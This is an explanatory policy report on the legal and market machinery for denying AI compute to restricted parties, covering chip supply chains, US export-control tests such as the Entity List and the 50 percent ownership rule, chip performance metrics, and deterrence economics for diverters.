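# Market and legal infrastructure for enforcing restrictions on AI compute

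## How AI chips reach their users, and where access can be refused

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. A company gets it by buying specialised chips or by renting time on chips that a cloud provider owns. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most powerful of these chips from Chinese companies while most of the world continues to buy them. Some researchers want governments to deny access in the same way to AI developers that break safety rules. A restricted entity is a party that an authority wants to cut off from compute, either entirely or above some amount. The authority seldom owns the chips, so it has to work through the firms that make them, sell them or rent them out. A gatekeeper is a firm that can block a violation by refusing to deal and is legally required to do so.

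### From the designer to the cloud customer

The H100 is a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit), the usual kind of AI chip, and it passes through several firms before an AI developer uses it. The American company NVIDIA designs the chip but does not fabricate it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) puts NVIDIA's share of data-centre GPU design at over 90 percent, so a buyer whom NVIDIA turns away has few alternatives. NVIDIA knows exactly what the chip can do and which firms it ships to, but much less about who will be using the chip two sales later.

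NVIDIA sends the design to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs). TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. It can see the design and refuse the designer, but it cannot see who will eventually use the chips, and the designer may be acting for someone else. US law already uses foundries to enforce chip restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes rules under which a foundry must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips if their designer lacks approved or authorised status. The foundry can overcome that presumption in only a few ways.

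A packager then mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC also dominates packaging, and no alternative has comparable scale or yield. A packager can count the finished chips and tie each one to its designer, but not to a user. Packaging is about the last stage at which inspectors could count nearly every frontier chip by visiting a handful of buildings.

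From there the chips go into servers. NVIDIA sells an eight-chip machine, and partner firms build systems with one to eight chips. The server maker knows its customer, the configuration and the delivery address, and if it also installs and repairs the machines, it probably knows which building they are in. Often the customer is a distributor that buys servers to resell. A distributor knows who paid and where the servers were delivered, but it mostly relies on the buyer's account of what happens afterwards, and the buyer may be another reseller.

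The data-centre operator holds the chips, their power supply and their network connection. Users have to send instructions to the chips over that network, so the operator can cut a user off at any time. It knows which account is using which machines, and for how long, but it may not know who is behind the account, because the cloud customer may be a shell company or may be renting the machines out again.

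The firms with the most power to refuse access know the least about the user, and a determined buyer can most easily replace the firms closest to the user. A seller can refuse only before it hands over the chip, but a cloud provider keeps the chip and can end the rental when it discovers that it should have refused the customer.

### Why compute is easier to withhold than data or algorithms

Making an AI system takes data, algorithms and compute, and only compute is physical. Sastry and colleagues built the standard argument for governing AI through hardware on this fact. Large amounts of compute are detectable because they use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, at 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip machine, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, most simply by unplugging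 a cable. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speeds. While one developer's job occupies a chip, nobody else can use that capacity.

Access to data and algorithms is harder to refuse. Once somebody publishes a method, anyone can easily copy it, and taking down the original doesn't stop the copying. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Sastry and colleagues use a rough scale that rates compute high for both detectability and excludability, data low for detectability and medium for excludability, and algorithms low for both. A trained model is hardly easier to control than data, since it is a file that a thief can copy.

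Finding a data centre does not reveal what its tenants are running. The operator has to record and report that, which somewhat reduces its customers' privacy. Some sites may also be hard to find because they are underground or inside other industrial plants. Running a single copy of a finished model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, far too few to detect from outside. Refusing compute is therefore most useful against a party that wants to train a large model or serve many users, and does little against someone who already has a model and wants to run it on a small scale.

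Chip manufacturing is much more concentrated than the trade in chips. ASML's most advanced machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A server reseller needs a warehouse, a bank account and some contacts, and a small cloud provider can open with a few racks. Each further sale adds a firm that somebody has to identify and supervise.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has identified the owners of most frontier AI chips but the locations of far fewer, according to figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the world's 20.2 million such chips, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and about 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. The chips in this last group are not contraband, and a good share of them presumably belong to ordinary businesses, but it is the group an evader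 would want to be in. Epoch's catalogue of data centres accounts for only 15 percent of all the chips, although it was meant to cover just the large sites.

Export controls nonetheless assume that authorities know a good deal about what happens to chips after the sale. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an authority would have to be able to verify who is using a chip and for what, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted parties from renting equivalent compute or combining weaker chips. Diversion is the movement of a lawfully sold chip, or of its use, to a party or place without authorisation. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities, so other institutions have to provide them.

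### Three purposes, and two kinds of ban

Most existing law restricting compute aims to keep it from a foreign rival. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on chips. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) aims to restrict China's access to technology that would modernise its military. Under this kind of control, a buyer can be refused because of where it is headquartered, even if it has done nothing wrong, so the gatekeeper needs to know about location and ownership. A rival state also needs compute in bulk, so the controls can be partly effective even if some compute gets through.

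With a sanctioned or criminal party, the authority objects to a particular person or company. Small quantities matter more here, because a gang that had stolen a model could run it on a few dozen chips. The party also has good reason to buy under another name, so the gatekeeper needs a list of barred parties and a way to detect aliases.

A developer that breaks safety rules is likely to be a well-known company, quite possibly a domestic one, with thousands of chips already installed. It is easy to identify, but it is hard to establish that it broke a rule and then to restrict its use of the compute it already has. Refusing it new chips would take a long time to affect its work, while ending its cloud contracts could stop a training run the same day. Sastry and colleagues suggested withholding compute from violators as an exploratory idea, and they disagreed among themselves about which such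 measures would be desirable.

An authority can pursue any of these purposes by banning a product or by banning a party. To apply a ban on a product, an engineer compares the chip's specification with a legal threshold, and the result holds for every unit of that model. A ban on a party requires the seller to check each sale separately, finding out who the buyer is, who owns it and whom it might be buying for.

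Suppliers can easily break US export rules by misunderstanding them, as in a case LexBlog describes. Exyte China was supplying equipment for a chip factory belonging to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List, the BIS list of parties that nobody may supply with controlled goods without a licence. The 884 items, worth about $2.85 million, included flowmeters and pressure transmitters, and local Chinese suppliers delivered them. Exyte China knew that SMIC was the end user but did not understand that goods already inside China still needed a US licence to go to SMIC. BIS pursued the company for the violation.

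US chip rules combine both kinds of ban. A chip's performance determines whether the rules cover it, and then the buyer's identity can matter as much as the destination. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security restates that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo, including China), wherever the company operates. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain, is headquartered in one of those places.

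### The legal terms

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on trade in commercial goods with possible military uses. They attach duties to certain events, including exports and re-exports. If a distributor ships an H100 server from California to Singapore, that is an export, which *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States. If the server is only passing through Singapore, the law treats the shipment as an export to its final destination. If a Singaporean buyer later sends the server to Malaysia, that is a re-export under *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2016), which covers shipments from one foreign country to another.

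The Bureau of Industry and Security's plain-language guidance describes an in-country transfer as an item going from one person to another within a single foreign country. The legal definition, in *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016), is wider and covers any change in the item's end use or end user within that country, so a server can be transferred without being moved.

A sale from a Texas distributor to a Virginia data centre is not, by itself, any of these events, so an American authority that wanted to cut off an American developer would need another law.

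A licence is the government's permission for a transaction that the rules otherwise forbid. According to licensing guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whether a seller needs one depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. BIS may review applications case by case, or it may start from a presumption of approval or denial. An end-use control requires a licence because of what the item is for and who will use it, even if the item and destination alone would not require one. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) contains an early example, which covers certain items meant for a supercomputer in China.

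Cloud rental fits these definitions awkwardly because the customer sends data and instructions over a network and gets results back, so no controlled hardware crosses a border. The authority may still be able to regulate rental under the wide definition of in-country transfer, because an operator that rents its machines to a new class of customer may have changed the machines' end use. The remote-access rule of November 2026 relies on this definition, along with controls on the original shipment.

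### Measuring a chip

A ban on a product needs a measure of the product. US rules use total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = \text{operations per second, in trillions} \times \text{bit length of the operation}$$

The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. AI chips can process shorter, less precise numbers faster. Multiplying speed by bit length stops a chip from scoring higher merely because its maker quotes the speed for shorter numbers. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts. By the usual convention, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total counts as two operations.

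NVIDIA's datasheet lists a speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers for the main version of the H100. According to a footnote, this figure assumes sparsity, a technique by which the chip skips zeros in suitably arranged data. Without sparsity the speed is half as high, and TPP uses this lower figure, which gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Using the published figure by mistake would give 31,664. At 16 bits the speed halves again and the bit length doubles, so the score is the same (989.5 × 16 = 15,832). Under the licensing rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, the scores of multiple chips are added together, so an eight-chip server scores 126,656.

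TPP is easy to calculate from a chip's datasheet, but it measures only arithmetic performance. It leaves out the size and speed of the memory and the links between chips, which also affect how well a chip trains or runs a large model.

### US chip controls, October 2022 to November 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed controls on advanced chips, and on computers containing them, bound for China. A year later it simplified the performance test, extended the licence requirement to many more countries and added the headquarters and ultimate-parent test, with effect from 17 November 2023. BIS issued two more rules on 2 December 2024, one of which added 140 names to the Entity List (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it published its *Framework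 for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have set up licensing for chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework (update to Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). Policy loosened for a time in January 2026, when BIS eased its review of licences to sell NVIDIA's H200, a successor to the H100, to China and Macau, on conditions set out in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The guidance of 31 May 2026 restated the headquarters test. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It added the control on overseas data centres that rent large amounts of compute to companies with Chinese headquarters, required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia,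 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (with an exception for American-owned companies), and formally repealed the 2025 framework.

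## Defining who is restricted

A restriction on a party must define that party in a way that sellers can apply to their customers. US export law lets the government do this in four ways. It can name the party on a list, extend the restriction to firms that a listed party owns, cover every firm with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a given country, or tell a single supplier by letter that it now needs a licence.

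### A list of names

BIS first used the Entity List in February 1997, against nuclear proliferation, and has since widened it to cover any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2025) that to list a party, officials need reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that it takes part in such activity or poses a significant risk of doing so. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, can add a party by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Each entry sets out which goods need a licence and how strictly BIS will review applications. For some parties, the licence requirement covers every item under the EAR.

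Checking a list takes little effort. The seller compares the names and addresses in the deal with the government's Consolidated Screening List, usually with software, and can do this before quoting a price.

Restrictions on listed companies are also easy to evade. Under BIS's traditional standard, an entry covers the named company and any branch in the same country that is not legally distinct from it. A separately incorporated subsidiary counts as a different party, even if the listed company owns all of it. A listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia also fell outside the requirements, unless BIS had listed the office too or the seller had information that the goods were meant for the Chinese company. Listed companies could therefore set up new firms to do their buying, and BIS had to find each one and add it by publishing another rule. The committee needs evidence and a vote for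 every name, while registering a company often takes only a few days.

Supplying a subsidiary that buys as an agent or shell for a listed party would probably break the law, according to BIS guidance quoted by Kharon, a company that sells ownership data. But an investigator has to show whom the subsidiary was buying for, which is much harder than matching a name to the list.

### Ownership of 50 percent or more

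On 29 September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule. Any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly, would face the same licence requirements as its owners. BIS took the threshold from the Treasury's sanctions office, which has used it for years. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* explains that the restrictions also extend to listed companies' foreign branches. The Malaysian sales office would therefore be covered.

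Stakes held by different listed parties add up. In BIS's example, listed Company A owns 35 percent of Company C and listed Company B owns 15 percent. Together they reach 50 percent, so sellers need a licence to supply C, and the stricter of the two owners' requirements applies. If C owns half of Company D, D falls under the rule as well. According to Kharon, the calculation restarts at each level, so once C is restricted, its whole stake in D counts, however little of C any one listed company owns.

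The seller now has to find out who owns the customer, who owns those owners, and in what proportions. Liability is strict, so a seller can break the rule without knowing that a listed party owns its customer, although BIS considers knowledge when it sets the penalty. If the seller knows that a listed party owns part of the customer but cannot establish how much, it must get a licence or find an applicable exception before selling. WilmerHale's *Beware of Affiliates* (2025) warns that companies unable to determine a foreign party's ownership may be unable to complete the sale. Under a names-only list, missing ownership information would not usually prevent a sale.

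BIS's estimates for the rule's main provisions total 260 more licence applications a year. At BIS's figure of 29.4 minutes per form, that is only about 127 hours of paperwork for the whole economy. The larger burden is researching all the foreign customers who turn out not to need an application. BIS acknowledged that this would take longer than screening names, especially where the owners are private companies, but argued that exporters already did similar work for Treasury sanctions and could buy the analysis from specialist firms. That is probably true of a large chipmaker, but a small server reseller may have no system for this research.

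A listed party can still keep a company outside the rule by holding only 49 percent of it, or by controlling it through directors or a contract while owning very little. BIS treats a large minority stake or overlapping boards as a red flag that the seller has to investigate, but neither triggers the licence requirement automatically. The rule also does not cover a listed company's unlisted parent. BIS kept the power to list individual affiliates below the threshold, and asked for comments on whether to lower it.

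The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China. It was due to return automatically unless BIS acted again (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025), but BIS has extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). The names-only standard therefore still applies as of early December 2026.

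China has treated its own list similarly. In April 2025 it barred exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to 16 US entities. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), it has suspended those measures for another two months from 10 November, following the latest round of trade talks, although exporters must still apply for licences. Because either government can trade away its definition of who is restricted, sellers have difficulty deciding whether to pay for ownership data without knowing if the law will require it in January, or at all.

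### One ownership chain under three tests

Suppose that L, a company on the list, owns 60 percent of a firm, M. M owns 45 percent of D, a data centre operator outside the United States that wants to buy chips. Nobody else on the list owns any of D.

With a names-only list, only L is restricted. A seller can supply D after a quick search, as long as it has no reason to think the chips are really for L.

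The 50 percent rule covers M because L, a listed company, owns 60 percent of it. M owns only 45 percent of D, so the rule does not cover D, though the seller has a red flag to investigate. If another listed company bought 5 percent of D, the total would reach 50 percent and D would become restricted.

It is tempting to multiply the stakes, which would give L an economic interest of 27 percent in D, but the rule ignores that figure. Small changes to the chain can produce odd results:

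| L's share of M | M's share of D | L's economic interest in D | Does the 50 percent rule cover D? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 27% | No |
| 60% | 50% | 30% | Yes |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | Yes |
| 49% | 100% | 49% | No |

In the last row, L has almost half the economic interest and the rule does not apply, while in the row above, a quarter is enough to trigger it. The advantage of the rule is that two sellers with the same share register will reach the same answer. However, a buyer with good legal advice can also work out the answer and arrange its shareholdings to avoid the restriction.

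A control test depends on who can decide what D does. Suppose hundreds of small investors hold the other 55 percent and M chooses most of the directors. M then controls D, L controls M through its majority stake, and D is restricted. If a single unrelated investor instead holds the 55 percent and appoints the management, D is probably not restricted. The percentages on the L–M–D chain are the same in both cases, so a seller would need to see the shareholder agreements, and perhaps D's loan and management contracts, to tell them apart. Most of these documents are private, and two careful sellers who read them could still disagree.

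Instead, the authority could itself investigate who controls a company. BIS can do this for denial orders, which bar a party from taking part in exports. It can extend an order to related persons after notifying them and giving them a chance to respond. Sellers then need to check only the names BIS publishes, but BIS has to investigate and the related company gets some warning.

### Headquarters and ultimate parents

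For the most powerful chips, the broader headquarters and ultimate-parent test already does much of what the Affiliates Rule would do. The test covers countries under US arms embargoes, of which the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg counted 22 when BIS introduced the test in 2023. A seller therefore needs a licence to send H100s to a listed Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary even while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. The suspension matters more for goods below the chip thresholds, and for subsidiaries whose listed parents are based outside the embargoed countries.

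The diffusion framework of January 2025 moved the licence requirement for the most powerful chips into a different part of the regulations, within a new worldwide licence requirement. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the framework, sellers asked whether the older headquarters test still applied. BIS responded with guidance on 31 May 2026, saying that the test did apply because the non-enforcement policy covered only buyers outside it.

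The legal status of the policy itself was also unclear. On 12 May the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, had decided that the non-enforcement announcement was a "rule" that could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, thought the decision would have limited practical effect because the GAO cannot force BIS to enforce anything.

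The guidance also allowed "bona fide" data centre operators that already had the chips, and otherwise complied with the rules, to keep using, storing and servicing them until further notice. Rosenbaum and Levitt noted that BIS did not define a bona fide operator or say when further guidance might come. This would make it hard for an operator with a Chinese parent to rely on the permission when planning.

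To apply the headquarters test, a seller has to trace the customer's chain of ownership to the top. Crowell & Moring advise exporters to identify customers' ultimate beneficial owners (the people or bodies that really own or control them) wherever the customers operate. For a publicly listed company, the annual report may be enough. For a private company in a country without a public ownership register, the seller may have only the customer's word and whatever an investigator can find.

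The guidance gives no percentage at which an owner becomes a parent. If L is in Beijing, it is certainly M's parent, but whether it is also D's ultimate parent is open to argument, because M owns only 45 percent of D. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule requires a wider inquiry, in which data centres, foundries and exporters must look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the embargoed countries or Macau. Under that rule, a seller would have to find L's interest in D, even if that interest did not trigger a licence requirement.

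The November rule also applies the test in some buyers' favour, by making an exception for American-owned companies in the five countries now subject to licensing. Morrison Foerster explains that the supplier must report each transaction made under this exception. The exception gives buyers in those countries a reason to falsely claim an American parent, as well as to hide a Chinese one.

A company can try to escape the restrictions by moving its headquarters or selling a majority stake to a friendly investor elsewhere. Its founders can also hold their shares personally, which removes the parent company from the ownership chain. These moves take more effort than registering a subsidiary and may mean giving up real control. The test's bigger drawback is that it covers ordinary businesses that no official suspects of anything. That breadth makes some sense when the aim is to limit a rival state's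 total compute, but the test doesn't help against one dangerous developer in a friendly country.

### A letter to one supplier

A government can impose a restriction quickly by writing directly to a company. BIS can use an "is informed" letter to tell a company, confidentially, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The company then knows that the rule applies to it, but it may still have to work out which customers the letter covers.

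On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent such a letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter did not restrict Anthropic's compute. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

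Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. After Anthropic added safeguards, he withdrew the controls on 30 June, ending the episode after 18 days (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

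The speed came partly from skipping steps that the Entity List requires. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The government also did not publish the letter, although Bloomberg obtained a copy and printed it four days later.

The legal basis for Lutnick's licence requirement was doubtful. He cited two provisions. One concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, but he applied the requirement to foreigners from every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Both require an export or a similar event, and BIS had long held that using software remotely is neither. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces BIS's position on cloud computing to a January 2009 advisory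 opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the hardest part of the government's case. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", but only if somebody releases the technology or its source code. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but doesn't see the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or its code. The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers, a practice called distillation. The essay responds that engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs. That seems the better reading of the existing rules. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada objected on statutory grounds in a lawsuit on 23 June,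 a week before Lutnick withdrew the controls.

A letter binds only the company that receives it. That is enough when one firm controls the product, as Anthropic does with its models. Letters to NVIDIA or TSMC would work fairly well for the same reason. With server resellers, the government would have to write to many firms, and a restricted buyer would need to find only one that had not received a letter.

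### Which law reaches a domestic developer

A sale inside the United States is not an export, so none of these techniques gives BIS a general power to cut off an American developer that uses chips domestically. The headquarters test applies only outside the United States, and the Affiliates Rule exempts US companies even when listed foreign parties own them.

The Anthropic letter interrupted domestic use only because the company could not quickly check its customers' nationality. A developer that could do so would have kept serving its American customers. Export law would be an even weaker way to deny a developer compute, because under BIS's older reading of "release", a foreign employee who runs a job on a chip learns no controlled information about how to make it.

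One part of the EAR applies to US persons, including companies, wherever the goods are. They need a licence before supporting certain activities, such as work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the military intelligence operations of particular countries. Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* notes that "support" includes any contract or service that a person knows may assist those activities, so a cloud provider's services could count. However, the listed activities do not include training a large model in breach of a safety rule.

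The Institute wrote its memorandum while President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was still in force, and ranked the Defense Production Act first among existing powers. Congress passed the Act during the Korean War to direct industry for national defence, and has since broadened its definition of "national defense" to cover many kinds of emergency. Title I allows the president to put some contracts ahead of others and to allocate materials, services and facilities. In theory, the government could come close to a domestic compute restriction by allocating chips only to developers that met its licensing conditions, or by ordering other developers to give priority to different work.

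Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. President Trump invoked it in April 2020 to keep scarce protective equipment in the country during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Biden administration's pandemic response used only the priority power, to increase the production of goods. The Institute considered an AI licensing scheme under Title I unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. A developer would certainly challenge such a scheme in court. The Act's powers also need periodic renewal, and the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025.

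Other parts of the Act are easier to use but less powerful. Section 705 lets the government demand information, and Biden's order relied on it to make developers report on large models and their safety tests. But reporting requirements don't stop a training run, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Title III lets the government fund industrial capacity, and it could attach conditions to the money, but a developer can turn the money down. Section 708 protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out voluntary agreements approved by the president. AI developers could use it to agree on a pause in larger training runs, but the developer that most needs restricting is the least likely to sign.

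The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most US sanctions, gives the president power over foreign exchange and over property in which a foreigner has an interest. It does not usually cover an American company that buys American chips with American money. The government might argue that a foreign investor in the company brings it under the Act, but using sanctions law against a domestic developer on that ground would invite a serious legal challenge. The Act also exempts "informational materials", which may include AI outputs. A separate order on information technology security, issued under the same emergency powers, deals with foreign adversaries and mainly concerns imports.

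The Institute also considered conditions on federal funding and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection powers promising for some kinds of AI oversight. Funding conditions bind only those who take the funds. The Commission could use consumer-protection law to punish a developer for deceiving the public about its safety practices, but that law was not written to limit how many chips a company may use. Overall, the Institute concluded that existing powers could not support a full system for licensing AI hardware and development, and that such a system would need new legislation.

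A statute aimed at domestic developers would have to regulate ordinary sales and rentals inside the country, and it would still have to define the restricted party. It could easily name a well-known developer, but that developer's staff could leave, take their methods with them and found a company in which the old one owns no shares. Neither a list of names nor a 50 percent rule would cover the new company. To cover it, the statute would need a test for successors, based on factors such as shared management, transferred models and common funding, and someone would have to apply that test before the new company's first cloud contract began.

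## Choosing who must enforce the restriction, and with what penalties

Restricted companies often pay more for chips than lawful buyers do, so some traders will want to supply them. An authority can try to make these sales unprofitable. It can also threaten to penalize the larger firms that sell or lend to the traders, since those firms are easier to find and have more to lose.

### When a fine deters

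The standard economic model of deterrence dates from 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the original article, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from any other use of their time and money. The expected utility of an offence is

$$EU = p\,U(Y - f) + (1 - p)\,U(Y)$$

where $Y$ is the gain, $f$ is the punishment expressed in money, $p$ is the probability of conviction and $U$ converts money into satisfaction. A firm that cares only about its average profit values the offence at $Y - pf$. If it would otherwise earn nothing, the punishment deters it when

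$$p \times f > Y$$

Suppose a trader buys $10 million of AI servers and resells them to a restricted company for $15 million, and the fine is twice the value of the shipment, or $20 million. The trader gains $5 million, so the chance of paying the fine has to exceed 5/20, or 25 percent, for the expected fine to exceed the gain.

That figure assumes that the trader keeps the $5 million even if caught, pays the whole fine at once and faces no other punishment. It also values the shipment at the purchase price. If the authority used the resale price, the fine would be $30 million and the threshold would fall to about 17 percent. Seizing the servers before the buyer pays for them would also lower the threshold, to about 14 percent with a $20 million fine, because a trader who was caught would lose $30 million in all and never collect the markup.

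A delayed fine deters the trader less. If the fine arrives four years after the sale and the trader discounts future money at 10 percent a year, the threshold rises from 25 to about 37 percent.

The markup matters most, because the fine stays tied to the value of the goods while the gain does not:

| Markup on the diverted shipment | Chance of paying a fine of twice its value that removes the profit |
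|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 100% | 50% |
| 200% | 100% |

At a markup above 200 percent, the trader profits even if BIS catches every shipment. Black-market prices tend to rise as chips become harder to get, so a restriction that starts to work needs a higher chance of detection to deter traders.

Becker's $p$ is the share of offences that end in conviction, which is lower than the share that investigators discover. If BIS detected 40 percent of diverted shipments but could prove only half of those cases, $p$ would be 20 percent, and diversion at the 50 percent markup would still be profitable.

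In Becker's model, an authority can halve the chance of conviction, double the fine and deter a risk-neutral firm just as well. Investigators cost money and fines cost almost nothing to impose, so the cheapest policy seems to be to catch very few offenders and impose ruinous fines on them. Becker saw limits to this, including that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh. He also cites studies of seven felonies in which the probability of conviction usually affected crime more than the severity of punishment did. The felonies included burglary and car theft, so the finding is weak evidence of how a server dealer would behave. For chips, the statutory maximum and the offender's ability to pay also limit the fine.

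### What US law allows, and what companies have paid

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can fine a company about $374,000 per violation (after the 2025 inflation adjustment) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million each and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also issue a denial order against the company.

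BIS has imposed the civil maximum in practice. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, shipped ion implanters to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a Chinese company on the Entity List, without a licence. According to BIS (2026), the machines were worth about $126 million and the penalty was about $252 million, the most the statute allowed. The company also agreed to audits of its compliance programme, and the employees and executives responsible no longer work there. It made the shipments in 2021 and 2022 and settled in February 2026, so a four-year delay between violation and penalty is realistic.

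The largest penalty BIS has ever imposed was smaller in proportion. In 2023, Seagate paid $300 million for shipping hard drives (not chips) to the Chinese company Huawei, according to Manufacturing Dive. The fine was around 27 percent of the drives' value of about $1.1 billion, and BIS said it was more than double Seagate's profit on the sales. By Becker's formula, a fine of that size would deter a company only if it saw nearly a 50 percent chance of having to pay.

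In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties over sales to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. All three companies are large, have American headquarters and could afford to pay.

### Firms with too little to lose

Suppose the trader with the $10 million shipment is a shell company formed for this sale. Its owners put in $1 million of their own and borrowed the rest. After the sale, they repay the loan and move the $5 million profit to another country. BIS can still impose a $20 million fine, but it can collect at most the $1 million left in the company. Even if the owners were certain to lose that $1 million, they would be $4 million ahead.

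The effective penalty is whichever is smaller, the fine or the assets the authority can reach:

$$p \times \min(f, A) > Y$$

Once $A$, the reachable assets, falls below the gain from a violation, no rate of detection is high enough to deter it, and raising the maximum fine would not help. Economists call such an offender judgment-proof. A new company in a country that does not enforce American penalties is a near-perfect example.

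One answer is to make the trader post a bond that it forfeits if the chips are diverted. With a 25 percent chance of detection, the bond would have to be $20 million to offset a $5 million gain. With a 10 percent chance, it would have to be $50 million, five times the value of the servers. Few honest resellers could tie up that much money. A smaller bond can still be useful if a surety company issues it, because the company stands to lose the money and will probably investigate the trader first.

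Personal liability is harder to escape by closing a company. The threat of prison can deter people who have hidden their money, and US prosecutors have brought criminal cases against chip smugglers. But this threat works only on people the authorities can identify and arrest. A diverter can pay a local resident to act as director while the beneficial owner stays in a country that will not extradite, so the law has to make the person who controls the company liable as well as the one who signed the papers.

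Losing the right to trade can cost an established company more than any fine. A distributor that earns $8 million a year from lawful chip sales would lose $40 million over a five-year ban, so even a 13 percent chance of a ban outweighs a one-off gain of $5 million from an illegal sale. The shell company has no lawful business to lose, so a ban would not deter it in this way. An authority could give new dealers something to protect by starting them on small volumes and letting them handle more as they build a record of compliance.

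A ban can also be too severe to use against a very large company. The Applied Materials settlement allows a three-year denial of export privileges only if the company breaks the settlement's terms. Applied Materials sells more than $25 billion of equipment a year, and chipmakers in the United States and allied countries depend on it. Its managers might reasonably doubt that BIS would carry out the threat.

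### Which firms make good gatekeepers

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, considered when the law should penalise third parties who might be able to prevent misconduct but are not its main authors or beneficiaries. Kraakman set four conditions. The misconduct must be serious, and the penalties that the state can realistically impose on the wrongdoer must be too weak to stop it. The third party must lack enough reason of its own to intervene. It must be able to block the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for a more willing firm. Finally, the law must be able to get the third party to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

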